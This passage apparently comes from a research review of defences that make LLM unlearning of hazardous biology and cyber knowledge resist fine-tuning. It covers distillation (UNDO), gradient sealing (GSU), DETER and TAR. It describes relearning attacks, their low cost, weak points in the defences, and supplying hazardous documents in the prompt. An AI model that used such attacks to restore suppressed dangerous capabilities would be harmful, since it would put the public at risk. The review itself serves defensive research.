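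All the models still caught up quickly. For DETER, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. After a longer attack, DETER's scores on medical questions were no better protected than those of a model trained with single tokens filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model once and left a comparison with TAR to later work.

Adversarial training could fit naturally into this scheme if some of DETER's suppression steps were computed on an attacked copy of the model, as in TAR. That would show whether simulating attacks adds anything when the defender starts early. The best loss might also have to change, since TAR worked better with entropy than with an unbounded loss, but in DETER's small models plain gradient ascent beat maximum entropy.

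### Copying the behaviour into other weights

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another, called the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether unlearning fails because models are trained towards the wrong outputs. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an ideal teacher on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the teacher on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical.

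This is about as good as unlearning by outputs can get, but it didn't last. When an attacker fine-tuned the bilingual student on Korean text for up to 500 steps, it relearned the language much faster than the teacher learned it. A student that copied the same teacher from random starting weights learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The two students behaved alike before the attack, so the difference was in their starting weights.

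No ideal teacher exists in practice, but an unlearned model can take its place. A student with random weights copies what the teacher does and never receives the knowledge that the teacher is hiding. This takes nearly as much computation as training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The student starts from

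$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise on the scale of a fresh model's weights. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation.

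Those results come from small models trained to unlearn Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, the researchers only shrank each weight by a quarter before distilling. UNDO improved resistance to the best of seven attacks in every comparison, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used to train the original model.

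Adversarial training should come after distillation if the two are combined. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs, but the teacher's resistance to fine-tuning is a property of its weights, so the student would probably not acquire it. Training the student against simulated attacks would avoid this problem and would start from weights that contain less hidden knowledge.

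### Blocking the attacker's gradients

Another method leaves the model in place and tries to weaken the signal that fine-tuning depends on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (a different group from the one behind WMDP), use the gates inside each layer, which pass their input $u$ through the function

$$\text{SiLU}(u)=\frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

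The gradient reaching a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function. The slope is 0.5 at $u=0$ but only about −0.012 at $u=-6$, so a gate learns about 40 times more slowly at $u=-6$ than at $u=0$.

Gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU) first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forget-set text and notes which gates' inputs rise the most. Then, in the original model, it pushes those gates' inputs below a negative threshold on forget-set text, while also suppressing the model's answers and training it on the retain set. GSU uses one simulated attack to find vulnerable gates but never trains the model against that attack.

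Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Zephyr-7B's weights for 150 steps on hazardous documents that the defender had not used. At step 125, the model defended with GSU scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions and 30.2% on its cybersecurity questions, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for the undefended model. The researchers had adjusted every defence to keep at least 95% of the model's general ability, and in a separate test, GSU models could still learn economics.

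However, the attack was too weak to show much. Plain RMU finished at 34.8% in biology and did slightly better than GSU against the strongest attack that kept the model useful. Yet Fan and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model to 61% with 20 forget-set examples. The attack may have been weak because its learning rate was a fifth of the lowest rate in TAR's simulated attacks. Each result also comes from a single run.

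The seal is only partial. In a 2-billion-parameter model that had to resist learning about invented authors, GSU reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on retain-set text. Even when the researchers blocked all learning through the most sensitive tenth of the channels, the attacker's gain fell by only 24%, because fine-tuning still works through other routes. An adversarial loop could help by repeatedly attacking the sealed model and sealing the routes each attack used.

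### Cheap attacks and supplied documents

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot of work for an attacker. With the same assumptions as before about hardware and prices, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* comes to

$$\frac{6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})}{1.2\times10^{14}}\approx1.05\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds}$$

or 29 GPU-hours, for about $60. Undoing DETER's billion-parameter model, by its own measure, takes less than two minutes on one such processor. Finding the text may be harder, but the attackers in *Deep Ignorance* used a ready-made collection of about 24,000 documents and went through it twice.

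An attacker may not need to teach the model anything, because models trained on filtered data could still use information about biological threats when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped against this, but not when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

Adversarial training could include a simulated attacker who supplies documents in the prompt. The model would then have to learn to ignore that text, which is closer to refusing than to forgetting, and refusing is TAR's weak point. This training would also make the model worse at reading ordinary biology papers.

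### A fundamental limit or too little training?

One reading of these results is that training a finished model can't remove its knowledge. The best evidence is that the bilingual model relearned quickly even after copying an ideal teacher, and that the image classifiers recovered forgotten pictures without being shown them again. Also, with the same number of tokens from the forget set, applying RMU after pretraining gave far less resistance than using DETER to spread suppression through pretraining.

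But none of these post-training methods simulated an attacker. Their results show that getting the outputs right isn't enough, which is the reason for adversarial training. The results with minor components are also evidence against a strict limit on what post-training can do, since they came from a finished model that kept almost all of its general ability. TAR's resistance to most of its designers' test attacks is further evidence against one.

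On the other reading, post-training defences have been too brief and too narrow. TAR became more resistant with longer simulated attacks, and all of its attackers fine-tuned on text. UNDO's resistance rose with the computation spent on repair. At 521 million parameters, DETER was 16 times as resistant as filtering when suppression started after 60% of pretraining, and 13.5 times as resistant when it started at the beginning. An early start therefore isn't essential for resistance, although it did less damage to biology knowledge. Both versions had far more ordinary training between suppression steps than any post-training defence has had, which is a further hint that those defences have been too brief.

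The comparison isn't exact, because DETER's models had trained on little medical text when the late suppression began, whereas a finished model has already learned the whole subject. In the smallest models, suppression without filtering still slowed the attacker, but it reduced general ability more. A developer could test the second reading by continuing to pretrain a finished model on filtered text for a substantial fraction of its original budget, interleaving varied simulated attacks throughout. If the model still relearned the subject as quickly as one treated with RMU, the case for a fundamental limit would be much stronger.
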